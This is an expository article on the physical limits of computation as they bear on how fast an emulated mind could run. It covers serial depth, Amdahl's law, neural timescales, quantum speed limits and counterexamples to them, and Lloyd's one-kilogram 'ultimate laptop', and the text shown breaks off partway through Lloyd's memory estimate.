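# Physical limits on the speed of computation and how fast minds could run

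## What it means for a simulated mind to run faster

The physical limits of computation are the bounds that the laws of nature place on how fast any device can process information, whatever its design or material. They apply to laptops and supercomputers, and they would also apply to a mind that ran as a program. Moving such a mind to a faster machine should make it think faster, which raises the questions of whether physics sets a top speed for it and whether the human brain, after hundreds of millions of years of nervous system evolution, already runs close to that speed.

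Both questions assume that a program can produce a mind. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively defend this assumption as the substrate-independence thesis, which holds that conscious experience can arise in many kinds of physical system, including silicon processors, if the system implements the right computational structures and processes. They list the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block among those whose views they reject. If Searle is right that running a program is never sufficient for having a mind, a faster machine would only produce a person's outward behaviour sooner, without anyone experiencing the passage of time. The limits on the machine hold either way, but their implications for minds depend on the thesis, which the discussion from here on assumes. A "simulated mind" is then a mind produced by running a program, and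 an "emulation" is a simulated mind copied from a particular brain.

### The speed-up factor

A mind's speed-up factor is the number of subjective seconds it experiences per second of outside time. Subjective time is time as measured by the mind's own succession of thoughts and experiences. An ordinary human brain has a factor of 1. At a factor of 1,000, a subjective year (8,766 hours) takes a little under nine hours of outside time. At a factor of a million, a thousand subjective years pass in the same nine hours. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage based on this arithmetic, in which an emulation does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

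A speedup factor compares two clocks. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, points out that nothing would change if everything sped up equally; "speeding up" means that more events of one kind occur relative to events of another. A fast mind would therefore notice its speed by observing the outside world. In a passage from *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Tomasik (2011) reproduces in *Sentience and clock speed*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an "upload", their word for an emulation, that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain. When it watches the world through a video camera, the world appears to have slowed down a thousandfold. *On the potential of superfast minds* describes a mind sped up 10,000 times that sees a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet over several hours. That is somewhat too long for a fall of one metre, which takes about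 0.45 seconds and would seem to last 75 minutes at that speed.

### Total speed and serial speed

Discussions of fast minds easily confuse three quantities: the total operations a machine performs per second across all its processors, the steps it can perform one after another per second, and the subjective seconds a mind running on it experiences per second. A machine's total operations per second can increase enormously without any increase in the other two. Suppose one data centre runs a thousand emulations side by side at a factor of 1, and another runs a single emulation at a factor of 1,000. Both may perform the same number of operations per second, and both produce a thousand subjective years per calendar year. But only the emulation in the second data centre finishes a year's thinking in about nine hours.

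The relation between the three can be put in two inequalities. Let *W* be the number of operations that a mind's program requires per subjective second, and let *D* be its serial depth over that second, meaning the number of steps that must come one after another however many processors are available. If the machine performs *R* operations per second in total and *f* successive steps per second, the speed-up factor *S* satisfies

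*S* ≤ *R*/*W* and *S* ≤ *f*/*D*.

The lower of the two ceilings limits how fast the mind can run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that simulating one second of the mind's activity takes *W* = 10^15 operations and *D* = 10^6 serial steps, on a machine that can perform *R* = 10^17 operations and *f* = 10^9 serial steps per second. Total operations would allow a speedup of 100 and serial steps a speedup of 1,000, so the mind could run at most 100 times faster than real time. Ten times as many processors could raise that to 1,000. A further millionfold increase in processors would add nothing, because each serial step can start only after the previous one finishes.

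AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* draws on economist Robin Hanson's reasoning about emulations to compare the computing power and memory that two of them, Anna and Ben, need. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory, since the contents of a brain take up the same space at any speed. However, doubling Anna's computing power doubles her speed only until she is limited by serial depth, the number of steps that must run one after another.

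### Serial depth and Amdahl's law

The depth of a computation depends on the task. Sandberg uses addition as the easy case. One processor adding up 1,024 numbers must perform 1,023 additions in sequence. With 512 processors, each can add one pair at the same time, then half of them can add the resulting pairs, and so on until the total is ready after ten rounds. The hard case is predicting the paths of three bodies that attract one another, where every position depends on the positions just before it. Splitting the work among processors can't remove that dependence, and the longest chain of dependent steps (the "critical path") sets the minimum time the task takes.

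Simulating a brain looks more like predicting the motion of three bodies than like adding up a sum. A program can update billions of neurons in parallel within one time step, but it can't start the next step until it has the results, because what each neuron does next depends on the signals the others have just sent. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) formalize this intuition in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They call a problem parallel if it can be solved by circuits whose width grows only polynomially with the size of the input and whose depth grows only as a power of the logarithm of that size. They call other problems inherently serial. They argue that predicting the motion of many particles is inherently serial because billiard balls bouncing off walls and one another can carry out any computation, so a general shortcut for predicting their motion would also be a general shortcut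 for computing.

Their argument assumes, as most complexity theorists do, that some problems solvable in polynomial time are inherently serial. It also concerns only the worst case, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most of the instances that occur in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. The result is therefore a reason not to count on a program that could compute an hour of a particular brain's activity without going through the minutes in order, but it doesn't rule one out.

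Even a small serial part is enough to spoil the benefit of extra processors. The computer architect Gene Amdahl (1967) observed that "data management housekeeping" made up about 40% of the instructions that computers executed, and that this work seemed to be sequential. A special-purpose design might halve the share but would hardly cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would then hold a parallel machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate. Amdahl's paper contains no equation. The formula now known as Amdahl's law, as Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, states it, is

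speed-up = 1 / (*s* + *p*/*N*),

where *s* is the fraction of the running time that a single processor spends on serial work, *p* = 1 − *s* is the rest, and *N* is the number of processors. (The speed-up here compares one machine with another; it equals a mind's speed-up factor only if the single processor already ran that mind at 1.) As *N* grows, *p*/*N* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*s*. With 1% serial work the ceiling is 100, and the middle column of the table shows how soon extra processors stop paying.

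| Processors | Same problem, finished sooner | Larger problem, same running time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,024 | 91 | 1,014 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 100 | about 990,000 |

The right-hand column comes from Gustafson's objection to Amdahl's law. At Sandia National Laboratories, three engineering programs with serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8% had run 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors, far more than the law seemed to allow. This was possible because people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems. When they simulate the same beam on a finer grid, for example, the parallel work grows while the serial work stays about the same. If *s′* is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, the "scaled speedup" is *N* + (1 − *N*)*s′*, which keeps growing with *N*.

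Engineers can use more processors to solve larger problems in the same time, but a given mind is a problem of fixed size. More processors could run a larger mind, model the same brain in more detail, or run additional minds alongside it, but none of these would increase a mind's speed-up factor. Amdahl's law, which assumes a fixed problem size, is therefore the relevant one. Once processors are plentiful, the mind can run faster only if the individual steps do, or if someone finds a program with fewer sequential steps.

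### Two readings of "lossless"

A high speed-up factor is easy to reach if the program may sacrifice accuracy. It could use coarser time steps, leave out neurons that seem unimportant, or let occasional errors stand. Sandberg warns against underestimating what approximation and "cheating" can achieve on the problem instances that matter, and much practical computing relies on both. But a top speed is hard to define if the computation may change as it speeds up. It is better to ask how fast a lossless computation could run, and "lossless" can mean two different things.

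"Lossless computation" can mean computation that carries out every step the program specifies and corrects every error. It can also mean computation that erases no information, so that every step could be undone. In this report, "lossless computation" always has the first meaning, and "reversible computation" means computing without erasure.

An ordinary laptop that runs a program without a fault is lossless but irreversible. Its basic components include AND gates, which take in two bits and output a 1 only if both were 1. When the output is 0, any of three different inputs could have produced it, so the gate has erased information even though it worked correctly. Conversely, a reversible machine may not be lossless. If a stray disturbance flips one of its bits, the machine carries the wrong bit to the end of the calculation without erasing anything.

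In practice, a long computation needs some of each property, but the properties conflict. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, notes that error correction and perception limit even reversible computers. Losslessness is also relative to a program. A machine may run an emulation's program without error even if the program is a poor copy of the brain, and more reliable hardware would not improve the copy.

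### The brain's basic timings

A speed-up factor of 1 means the pace of an ordinary human brain, whose processes run on several timescales. Among the fastest is the spike, the brief electrical pulse with which a neuron signals. It lasts 0.5 to 2 milliseconds, according to the review *"Knowing It Before Blocking It," the ABCD of the Peripheral Nerves* (Sonawane, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). The fibre cannot fire again under any stimulus for 1 to 2 milliseconds from the start of a spike, which limits it to at most 500 to 1,000 spikes per second. Crossing a synapse, the junction to the next cell, takes another 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds.

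Spikes also take time to travel along nerve fibres. *Increased Conduction Velocity as a Result of Myelination* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001) gives speeds of about 0.5 to 10 metres per second along bare fibres and up to 150 along fibres wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulating layer. Sonawane and colleagues put the maximum at 120, and BioNumbers' *Axon diameter and conduction velocity* gives the same figure for monkeys. A range of roughly 0.5 to 120 metres per second is good enough for most purposes, but only very thick fibres, about 20 micrometres across in the monkey, reach the top of it.

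Connections within the human cortex are much slower. Van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, used electrodes already placed on the brains of 74 epilepsy patients to stimulate one spot with a short pulse and time the response at others. In adults the response typically peaked after 20 to 30 milliseconds, which implies a speed of 3 to 6 metres per second over long-range connections. Because the timing runs to the peak of the response, it includes the receiving cells' reaction time as well as the signal's travel time.

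Responses that involve much of the brain take longer still. In an experiment reported in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (2007), people saw a stimulus and then, after a varying delay, a mask that could hide it from awareness. Brain activity matched what they reported seeing only from about 270 to 400 milliseconds after the stimulus, across a network of frontal, parietal and temporal regions. Other papers give earlier times. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (2011) estimates that information about a stimulus begins to spread widely at 200 to 280 milliseconds, and *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* (2026) describes a candidate signature of awareness near 200 milliseconds in sensory regions, in addition to the later, more widespread one.

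Researchers have not settled which of these, if any, marks the onset of experience. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) tested two leading theories together with 256 participants. The results challenged central claims of both, including the workspace theory's prediction of a burst of brain-wide activity when a stimulus disappears. A rough figure of a few tenths of a second is enough for comparing speeds. An emulation running 1,000 times as fast would have to complete the same response in a few ten-thousandths of a second.

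Electronic parts are much faster than neurons. Sandberg reports that semiconductor devices can switch in picoseconds, and a picosecond is a billionth of a millisecond. A simulated spike may take many switching operations in sequence, so this ratio doesn't imply a billionfold speed-up. It does suggest that the millisecond timescale is specific to neurons rather than a limit on matter in general.

### Four constants

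Limits on matter in general come from four constants of nature. The speed of light *c*, about 3 × 10^8 metres per second, caps how quickly one part of a computer can affect another, so the faster a mind of a given size thinks, the slower the signals crossing it seem to that mind. The reduced Planck constant *ħ*, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, relates how fast a physical system can change to its available energy, and could therefore limit how short a single step can be. The gravitational constant *G* determines how much mass and energy fit into a region before it collapses into a black hole, so it could limit how tightly a computer can be packed. Together with *c* and *ħ*, it also gives the Planck time of about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, a candidate for the shortest possible step. Boltzmann's constant *k*_B converts temperature into energy and sets the Landauer limit, *k*_B *T* ln 2, which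 is the least heat that a computer at temperature *T* releases when it erases one bit.

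## How energy limits the rate at which a physical system can change

Every step of a computation is a physical change, such as a voltage rising, a magnet reversing or an atom moving to a higher energy level, and the step is not over until the change is complete. Quantum speed limits are theorems that give the minimum time for such a change, which depends only on Planck's constant and the energy of the system. Physicists have tested these theorems in the laboratory. Whether they also limit a computer's clock speed is a separate question, though many papers assumed they do before anyone looked for a counterexample.

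### Why a logical step needs an orthogonal state

A bit is useful only if the rest of the machine can distinguish its 0 from its 1. Quantum mechanics describes the state of a system by a vector, written |ψ⟩, and the overlap between two such vectors determines how reliably a measurement can distinguish the states. An overlap of size 1 means that the states are the same, and an overlap of 0 means that they are orthogonal (at right angles). A measurement can distinguish two states every time only if they are orthogonal. If a machine flipped its bits only most of the way, so that the next component misread one in a million, a program of 10^15 operations would contain about a billion errors. *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) therefore takes the transition from a state to an orthogonal one as the elementary step of a computation.

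Energy determines how fast the phase of a quantum state rotates. A state with one definite energy *E*_n only picks up the phase factor e^(−i*E*_n*t*/ħ), which no measurement on the system can detect, so it never changes observably, however much energy it has. A system can change only if it is in a superposition of at least two energies, whose phases rotate at different rates. As the phases drift apart, the overlap with the starting state shrinks. The spread and the mean of the energy distribution each limit how fast this can happen.

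### The limit from the spread of energy

Werner Heisenberg's 1927 uncertainty relations included one for energy and time, Δ*E*Δ*t* ≳ ħ, which proved much harder to interpret than the one for position and momentum. Unlike position and momentum, time is not a property that one can measure on a particle. Deffner and Campbell (2017), in *Quantum speed limits*, credit the Soviet physicists Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm with the first sound reading, published in 1945. In this reading, Δ*t* is the time that a system with energy spread Δ*E* needs to change appreciably.

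Their derivation starts from a general fact of quantum mechanics: the average of any measurable quantity changes at a rate of at most 2Δ*E*/ħ times the quantity's own spread. Let the quantity be a test of whether the system is still in its initial state, and let *p* be the probability that the test succeeds. The spread of such a yes-or-no quantity is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so

|d*p*/d*t*| ≤ (2Δ*E*/ħ) √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

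Writing *p* as cos²θ turns this into a limit on how fast an angle can grow: θ increases by at most Δ*E*/ħ per second. The system starts at θ = 0 and reaches an orthogonal state at θ = π/2, so the Mandelstam–Tamm limit is

*t* ≥ πħ/(2Δ*E*).

The Mandelstam–Tamm limit does not by itself show that a fast computer needs much energy, because a system can have a low mean energy and a very large spread if it has a small chance of being at a very high energy. *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, by Margolus and Levitin, describes a superposition of two low levels and two very high ones whose spread can grow without bound while its mean energy stays the same. For such states, the minimum time set by the Mandelstam–Tamm limit falls towards zero, so the limit leaves open whether a machine with a fixed mean energy could change arbitrarily fast.

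### The limit from the mean energy

Margolus and Levitin closed this gap in 1998. They proved that a system whose mean energy is *E* above its lowest possible energy needs at least

*t* ≥ πħ/(2*E*) = *h*/(4*E*)

to reach an orthogonal state, where *h* = 2πħ is Planck's original constant, about 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The proof needs only one inequality about cosines.

1. Write the starting state as a superposition of the system's energy levels, |ψ(0)⟩ = Σ *c*_n|*E*_n⟩. The probability of level *n* is |*c*_n|², and these probabilities add up to 1. Measure energy from the lowest level, so that no *E*_n is negative.
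2. After a time *t* each level has picked up its phase: |ψ(*t*)⟩ = Σ *c*_n e^(−i*E*_n*t*/ħ)|*E*_n⟩.
3. The overlap with the starting state is therefore *S*(*t*) = Σ|*c*_n|² e^(−i*E*_n*t*/ħ). Its real part is Σ|*c*_n|² cos(*E*_n*t*/ħ), and its imaginary part is −Σ|*c*_n|² sin(*E*_n*t*/ħ).
4. For every *x* ≥ 0, cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*). The two sides are equal at *x* = 0 and *x* = π. Between those points their difference rises from zero and falls back to it, and beyond π the right-hand side is below −1, which no cosine can be.
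5. Put *x* = *E*_n*t*/ħ and apply the inequality to every term of the real part: Re *S* ≥ Σ|*c*_n|² [1 − (2/π)(*E*_n*t*/ħ) − (2/π) sin(*E*_n*t*/ħ)].
6. Add up the terms. The probabilities sum to 1, the sum of |*c*_n|²*E*_n is the mean energy *E*, and the sine terms make up the imaginary part of *S*. Hence Re *S* ≥ 1 − 2*Et*/(πħ) + (2/π) Im *S*.
7. When the state is orthogonal to the starting state, *S* = 0, so both its real and its imaginary part vanish. What remains is 0 ≥ 1 − 2*Et*/(πħ), or *t* ≥ πħ/(2*E*).

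The inequality in line 4 fails for some negative values of *x*, so the theorem counts energy from the lowest level. The proof also assumes that the system is isolated and that the laws governing it do not change over time. For a device driven from outside, the system has to include the power supply and controls, and their energy has to be counted too.

### The NOT gate, and some numbers

The simplest gate, NOT, reaches the limit exactly. In a qubit, a quantum system with two levels, whose levels have energies 0 and 2*E*, the logical 0 can be the equal superposition (|0⟩ + |2*E*⟩)/√2 and the logical 1 the superposition with a minus sign, (|0⟩ − |2*E*⟩)/√2. The two states are orthogonal, and each has mean energy *E*. If nothing disturbs the qubit, the phase of the upper level rotates at 2*E*/ħ radians per second. After half a turn, which takes πħ/(2*E*), the plus sign has become a minus sign,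 so the 0 has become a 1. Another half turn restores the 0, as applying NOT twice should.

Frank (2005), in *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation*, uses this example to argue that energy is the rate at which a system computes, measured by how fast its state vector moves. He adds that in practice only a small fraction of a typical machine's energy takes part in its logic, while the rest holds the structure together, carries away heat or does nothing useful.

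A system with a mean energy of 1 electronvolt (the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt) needs at least *h*/(4*E*) ≈ 1.03 × 10^-15 seconds, about a femtosecond, to flip. A nerve spike lasts roughly a trillion times as long. The minimum time is inversely proportional to the energy, so at ten electronvolts a flip could take as little as a tenth of a femtosecond.

A long computation cannot change state this quickly, because it has to pass through many different states, and alternating between two is the fastest kind of change. Margolus and Levitin show that a system running through a closed cycle of *N* mutually orthogonal states needs an average time of at least ((*N* − 1)/*N*) × *h*/(2*E*) per step. This minimum is *h*/(4*E*) when *N* = 2 and approaches *h*/(2*E*) for long cycles. They therefore give a computer's processing rate as 2*E*/*h*, or about 3 × 10^33 operations per second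 for each joule.

This rate is a total for the whole machine, so energy limits *R*, the total number of operations per second. If the energy is divided among many independent parts, their maximum rates add up to the maximum for the undivided system. A chain of successive steps gets only the share of energy that the machine devotes to it. The invented mind from the discussion of serial depth needed 10^15 operations and 10^6 successive steps per subjective second. If energy were the only constraint, this mind could run extremely fast on very little of it. One electronvolt would permit 4.8 × 10^14 operations per second in all, enough to run the mind at about half of normal speed, and one joule would permit a speed-up of 3 × 10^18.

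### Bremermann's earlier limit

The idea that physics limits how fast data can be processed predates the Margolus–Levitin theorem. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, Bremermann (1962) conjectured that no system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. The unrounded figure is *c*²/*h*, or about 1.36 × 10^47 bits per second per gram.

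Bremermann argued that a machine of mass *m* has at most the energy *mc*² with which to represent its bits physically. It stores the most bits by dividing this energy among many markers, each of which either holds a quantum of size Δ*E* or is empty. To read a marker, the machine must measure energy to an accuracy of Δ*E*, and Bremermann took the uncertainty relation to mean that such a measurement lasts at least *h*/Δ*E*. In a time Δ*t* the machine can then read at most *mc*²Δ*t*/*h* bits. He concluded that speed alone would not solve problems like chess, because even a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process only about 10^93 bits, far fewer than the 10^120 possible sequences of moves.

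Bremermann's derivation is weak because it treats Δ*t* as the duration of a measurement. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had argued a year earlier that the energy–time relation does not connect how long a measurement takes with the energy it transfers to the observed system. Deffner and Campbell explain that the relation describes a timescale intrinsic to the system's evolution. The derivation therefore rests on a principle that is not part of quantum mechanics. Bremermann himself called the result a conjecture because the argument "does not penetrate all the ramifications of the problem."

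Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, objects instead that Bremermann ignored the size of the processor, the finite speed of signals inside it, and gravity. For a processor with the mass of the Earth, the limit would imply operations lasting 10^-75 seconds, far less than the Planck time. The objection is only partly fair, because Bremermann counted the bits flowing through all of a machine's channels at once, so his rate doesn't require any single operation to be that short. His paper also reports an argument by W. W. Bledsoe that signal travel, at densities found on Earth, keeps the time for one memory access above 10^-20 seconds. Gorelik's objection does apply when the limit is treated as the clock rate of a serial machine.

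Bremermann's number has held up better than its derivation. Setting *E* = *mc*² in the Margolus–Levitin limit gives 4*c*²/*h* flips per second per kilogram, or 2*c*²/*h* for long sequences. These rates are four times and twice Bremermann's value, though they count changes of state rather than bits transmitted. The physicist Seth Lloyd later based his estimate for a one-kilogram computer on them.

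### How tight the limits are

After 1998 physicists had two limits, one based on a state's mean energy *E* and the other on its energy spread Δ*E*. Since both must hold, the change takes at least the larger of *h*/(4*E*) and *h*/(4Δ*E*). Levitin and Toffoli showed that only an equal superposition of two energy levels, the state in the NOT gate above, reaches this combined limit exactly. In that state Δ*E* = *E*. When Δ*E* and *E* differ, no state reaches the limit, but some come arbitrarily close to it. No tighter limit can therefore be derived from the mean and the spread alone.

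Noise can keep a system slightly below the Margolus–Levitin speed limit. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches the limit, including those in mixed states, where the observer knows only the probabilities of several possible quantum states. A mixed state that gives some probability to every possible configuration can never reach the limit.

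Laboratory tests of the limits have to measure how far a state has moved together with its mean energy and energy spread. Ness, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Observing crossover between quantum speed limits*, did this with atoms held in a row of laser-light traps 433 nanometres apart. A 45-nanosecond laser pulse put each atom into a superposition of two internal states that responded to different traps. The experimenters had shifted one trap sideways, so one part of the superposition began to slide down the side of its trap while the other stayed in the starting state. A second pulse made the two parts interfere. The contrast of the interference pattern gave the overlap between the moving state and the original, the pattern's phase gave the mean energy, and the initial decline in contrast gave the energy spread.

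They repeated this for 34 combinations of trap shift and starting vibration, and the overlap never fell faster than the combined limit allows. In most runs, the energy spread set the stricter limit the whole time. In a few, where the atom started in its lowest vibration and the shift was small, the mean energy set the stricter limit at later times.

An atom in such a trap does not reach the limit because it has many levels, but a single qubit can. In *Quantum highway* (2024), Zhu, Gao and colleagues prepared a superconducting qubit in an equal superposition and found that its overlap with the starting state fell to zero after about 40 nanoseconds, as the theorem predicts for this qubit. By the formula *h*/(4*E*), this time corresponds to an effective mean energy of 2.6 × 10^-8 electronvolts. When they switched on a microwave drive, the state rotated about a tilted axis and never became orthogonal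 to its starting state. The chains and grids of six and nine qubits they tested also stayed within the limits, as did the two-, three- and infinite-level systems in *Testing the unified bounds of the quantum speed limit* (2024).

### From a least time to a top clock speed

If each operation takes at least *h*/(4*E*), one might infer that *G* operations in a row take at least *G* times as long, so that no computer with energy *E* could have a clock faster than 4*E*/*h*. *Spacetime foam* (Ng, 2008) states this as a limit on any computer's rate of operations. When Levitin and Toffoli's result came out, Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009) reported Levitin's view that no choice of hardware, software or algorithm could overcome it. He called the bound "an absolute law of nature, just like the speed of light," and estimated that Moore's law, the doubling of computing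 speed every two years or so, would reach it in 75 to 80 years.

The step relies on an unstated assumption that every gate must take the machine to a new orthogonal state. This is roughly true of an ordinary computer. A gate that changes a stored bit moves it from one distinguishable state to another, and intermediate results must be readable because later gates use them. But the theorem limits only how quickly a machine can reach an orthogonal state, not how many gates it can carry out on the way.

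In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) discusses two reasons the premise seemed safe. One is the point about ordinary gates, and the other concerns timing. A system with a small energy spread Δ*E* cannot mark moments more precisely than about ħ/Δ*E*. If gates followed one another faster than that, it would seem impossible to tell which came first, and a program whose instructions run in an uncertain order is useless. Jordan then describes a machine that avoids both problems.

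### Jordan's counterexample

The machine has two registers. One holds the data, and the other is a clock that holds *x*, the number of gates carried out so far. Fixed interactions connect them, so that when the clock moves from *x* − 1 to *x*, gate number *x* acts on the data. Moving back from *x* to *x* − 1 undoes that gate. Once prepared, the machine runs without outside control. The design goes back to the physicist Richard Feynman.

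Let |*h*_x⟩ be the state of the data after the first *x* gates. The state of the whole machine is then a superposition

Σ ψ(*x*) |*h*_x⟩|*x*⟩,

where |ψ(*x*)|² is the probability of finding the clock at *x*. The interactions make ψ obey, to a good approximation, the equation for a free particle moving along a line. The engineer can therefore start the machine with a wavepacket, a smooth hump of probability spread over many clock values, and give it a momentum towards larger *x*. The hump travels along the clock and the calculation advances with it.

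If the hump were only one clock value wide, each tick would move it to a completely new place. The new state would be orthogonal to the old one, so the speed limit would apply to every gate. Jordan makes the hump about *G* values wide, where *G* is the number of gates in the program. When it moves by one value, it still overlaps almost entirely with its previous position. The state becomes orthogonal to the original only after the hump has moved its own width, which is about *G* gates' worth of clock values.

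Part of a wide hump might start on clock values where the calculation is already under way, so Jordan adds about *G* idle steps before the program and *G* after it. The hump starts on the first idle stretch, where no gate has acted, crosses the program, and ends on the last idle stretch, where all the gates have acted. On the way, the machine passes through essentially three orthogonal states (before, during and after the program), however many gates the program has.

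Real wavepackets spread as they travel, so Jordan also works out an example with 2*G* idle steps at each end and an initial width of *G*/4. A measurement at the end has at least an 88% probability of finding the calculation complete. In a second version, he uses a different set of interactions that lets the wavepacket keep its shape. The table shows how the main quantities scale with *G* when the strength of each interaction is fixed.

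| Quantity | Spreading wavepacket | Shape-preserving wavepacket |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out *G* gates | grows as *G*² | grows as *G* |
| Clock speed (gates per second) | falls as 1/*G* | constant |
| Energy spread | falls as 1/*G*² | falls as 1/*G* |
| Mean energy above the lowest level | falls as 1/*G*² | does not shrink |
| Clock speed divided by energy spread | grows as *G* | grows as *G* |

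In the first version, a program of a million gates runs at a thousandth of the clock speed of a program of a thousand gates, but with a millionth of the energy, so it performs a thousand times as many gates per second per unit of energy. With a long enough program, the gate rate exceeds any limit of the form "a constant times *E*/*h*." The quantum speed limit still holds, because energy multiplied by running time stays roughly constant, which allows only the three orthogonal states.

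The gates still act in order because the only uncertainty is how far the calculation has got. Every term in the superposition pairs a clock value *x* with data on which exactly the first *x* gates have acted, in the right order, so no term contains gate 7 without gate 6. Similarly, someone might not know which station a train has reached but still be certain that it passed the earlier ones in sequence. The time at which each gate acts in Jordan's machine is very uncertain, but these uncertainties are correlated, so gate 7 comes late whenever gate 6 does.

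### What the counterexample leaves standing

Jordan's machine saves energy, but its clock speed does not rise with *G* in either version. Making it rise while the energy spread stays fixed would require strengthening all the interactions, by a factor of about *G*² in the first version and *G* in the second. Ever stronger interactions may be as hard to obtain as energy. Jordan leaves open whether a machine could have an unlimited clock speed if energy and interaction strength were both limited.

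The machine is also large for long calculations, because the simplest version of its clock needs about one qubit for every gate in the program. Jordan can shrink the clock considerably, but only by making more qubits interact at once, and he had not found a way to do this using only interactions between neighbouring qubits.

The saving depends on nobody measuring how far the calculation has got. If an outside device read the clock halfway through, the hump would collapse to a narrow one, which has a large energy spread. An emulated mind that talked to people, or stored a legible record of each thought as it occurred, would need distinguishable states along the way. The energy limit would apply to each of those states, but not obviously to the many small steps between them.

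Jordan thinks it unlikely that computers can be infinitely fast, but argues that a limit on clock speed requires physical assumptions beyond those about energy. He proposes two, a maximum density of information and a maximum signal speed. If there are at most ρ qubits per unit of volume, neighbours are about ρ^(−1/3) apart, so with signals of speed *v* a gate acting on two of them takes at least about ρ^(−1/3)/*v*. For qubits an atom's width apart (10^-10 metres) and signals at the speed of light, this is about 3 × 10^-19 seconds, however much energy the machine has.

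Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, gives a second, much simpler counterexample. A device receives a long string of 0s and 1s and counts the 1s, keeping only the remainder after division by 2*n*. At the end, it only has to name one of two values, 0 or *n*, that the remainder does not equal. A conventional computer would flip at least one bit for each 1 it receives. Sinitsyn instead rotates a single qubit by an angle of π/*n* for each 1, so a full flip would take *n* rotations. With a control field of the same strength, the qubit can count *n* times faster. The intermediate states are not orthogonal, so they cannot be read reliably, but the two that matter at the end, at angles 0 and π, are orthogonal.

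However, small errors in the rotations accumulate. Sinitsyn estimates that, with trapped ions of the quality available in 2017, the answer for a string of about 10,000 digits would be wrong with a probability of 10% in the worst case, or about 1% with three qubits and a majority vote. The example shows that the premise can fail for useful work, although few problems require so little information about such a long input.

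*Quantum Frequential Computing* (Woods, 2024) returns to the ordinary case, in which the data must reach a new orthogonal state at every gate. Energy does then limit the clock. For a computation of fixed duration, the number of gates per second can rise at most in proportion to the power (the energy supplied divided by the running time). If the part of the machine that triggers the gates behaves classically, the rate can rise only as the square root of the power. Woods illustrates this with a sliding puck that triggers a gate each time it moves its own length. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so doubling the rate takes four times the energy.

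Woods also proves that, in theory, programmable computers can come arbitrarily close to both rates of growth. A one-qubit NOT gate makes full use of its energy as it swings between two states, but it can't run a program. The machine in Woods's construction can run any program, and its clock speed can grow almost in proportion to its energy if its control system exploits quantum effects. A hundred times the power would then give nearly a hundred times the speed, compared with ten times under classical control.

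That construction does not include error correction. Jordan had also asked whether a machine like his could tolerate noise and imperfect parts while running at vanishingly small energies, and knew of no answer. His counterexample refutes the general claim that energy alone limits clock speed, but until that question is answered, it does not provide a way to run a long, lossless computation faster than 2*E*/*h*.

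## How much a kilogram of matter could compute

The Margolus–Levitin limit caps a computer's operations per second in proportion to its energy, which for a mass *m* is at most *mc*². In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd (2000) combined these limits to find the maximum speed of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer he called the "ultimate laptop." The calculation relies only on the constants of nature and the premise that all the computer's energy can go into logic, so it doesn't depend on forecasts of future technology.

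### Operations per second

One kilogram is equivalent to 8.99 × 10^16 joules. A gate with mean energy *E* can flip a bit 2*E*/(πħ) times per second, so if all of the energy goes into gates, the laptop performs at most

2*mc*²/(πħ) ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

This is twice the rate that Margolus and Levitin give for long computations, because Lloyd counts flips back and forth between two states. Such flips are enough for ordinary logic. A Toffoli gate flips its third bit only if the first two are both 1, and applying it twice restores the original bits, as with NOT. With suitable fixed inputs, it can act as a NOT gate, an AND gate or a copier, and any program can be built from those. The figure assumes that each operation leads to a new distinguishable state, which Jordan's machine avoids.

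### Many slow gates or a few fast ones

If the laptop divides its energy *E* equally among *N* gates, each gate has energy *E*/*N* and can perform 2*E*/(πħ*N*) operations per second. The total for all the gates is still 2*E*/(πħ), whatever *N* is. With a thousandth as many gates, each one can therefore run a thousand times faster.

Concentrating the energy in fewer gates makes each one faster, which raises *f*, the number of successive steps per second. If one gate had all the kilogram's energy, it would flip every 1.8 × 10^-51 seconds. That is about 30 million times shorter than the Planck time, so the energy can't be concentrated that far if the Planck time is a real minimum. A machine with very few active bits also has very little memory to work on.

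### Memory, and the rate for each bit

A system that can be in any of *W* distinguishable states can store log₂ *W* bits. Its thermodynamic entropy depends on the same number of states, *S* = *k*_B ln *W*, so the largest possible memory is the largest possible entropy divided by *k*_B ln 2. Calculating this exactly for Lloyd's one-kilogram, one-litre laptop would require a complete theory of particles and gravity, so Lloyd estimates it by treating the laptop as a box of light in thermal equilibrium.

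1. Photons at temperature *T* in a volume *V* have a total energy of π²*V*(*k*_B*T*)⁴/(15ħ³*c*³). Setting this equal to *mc*² gives a temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin.
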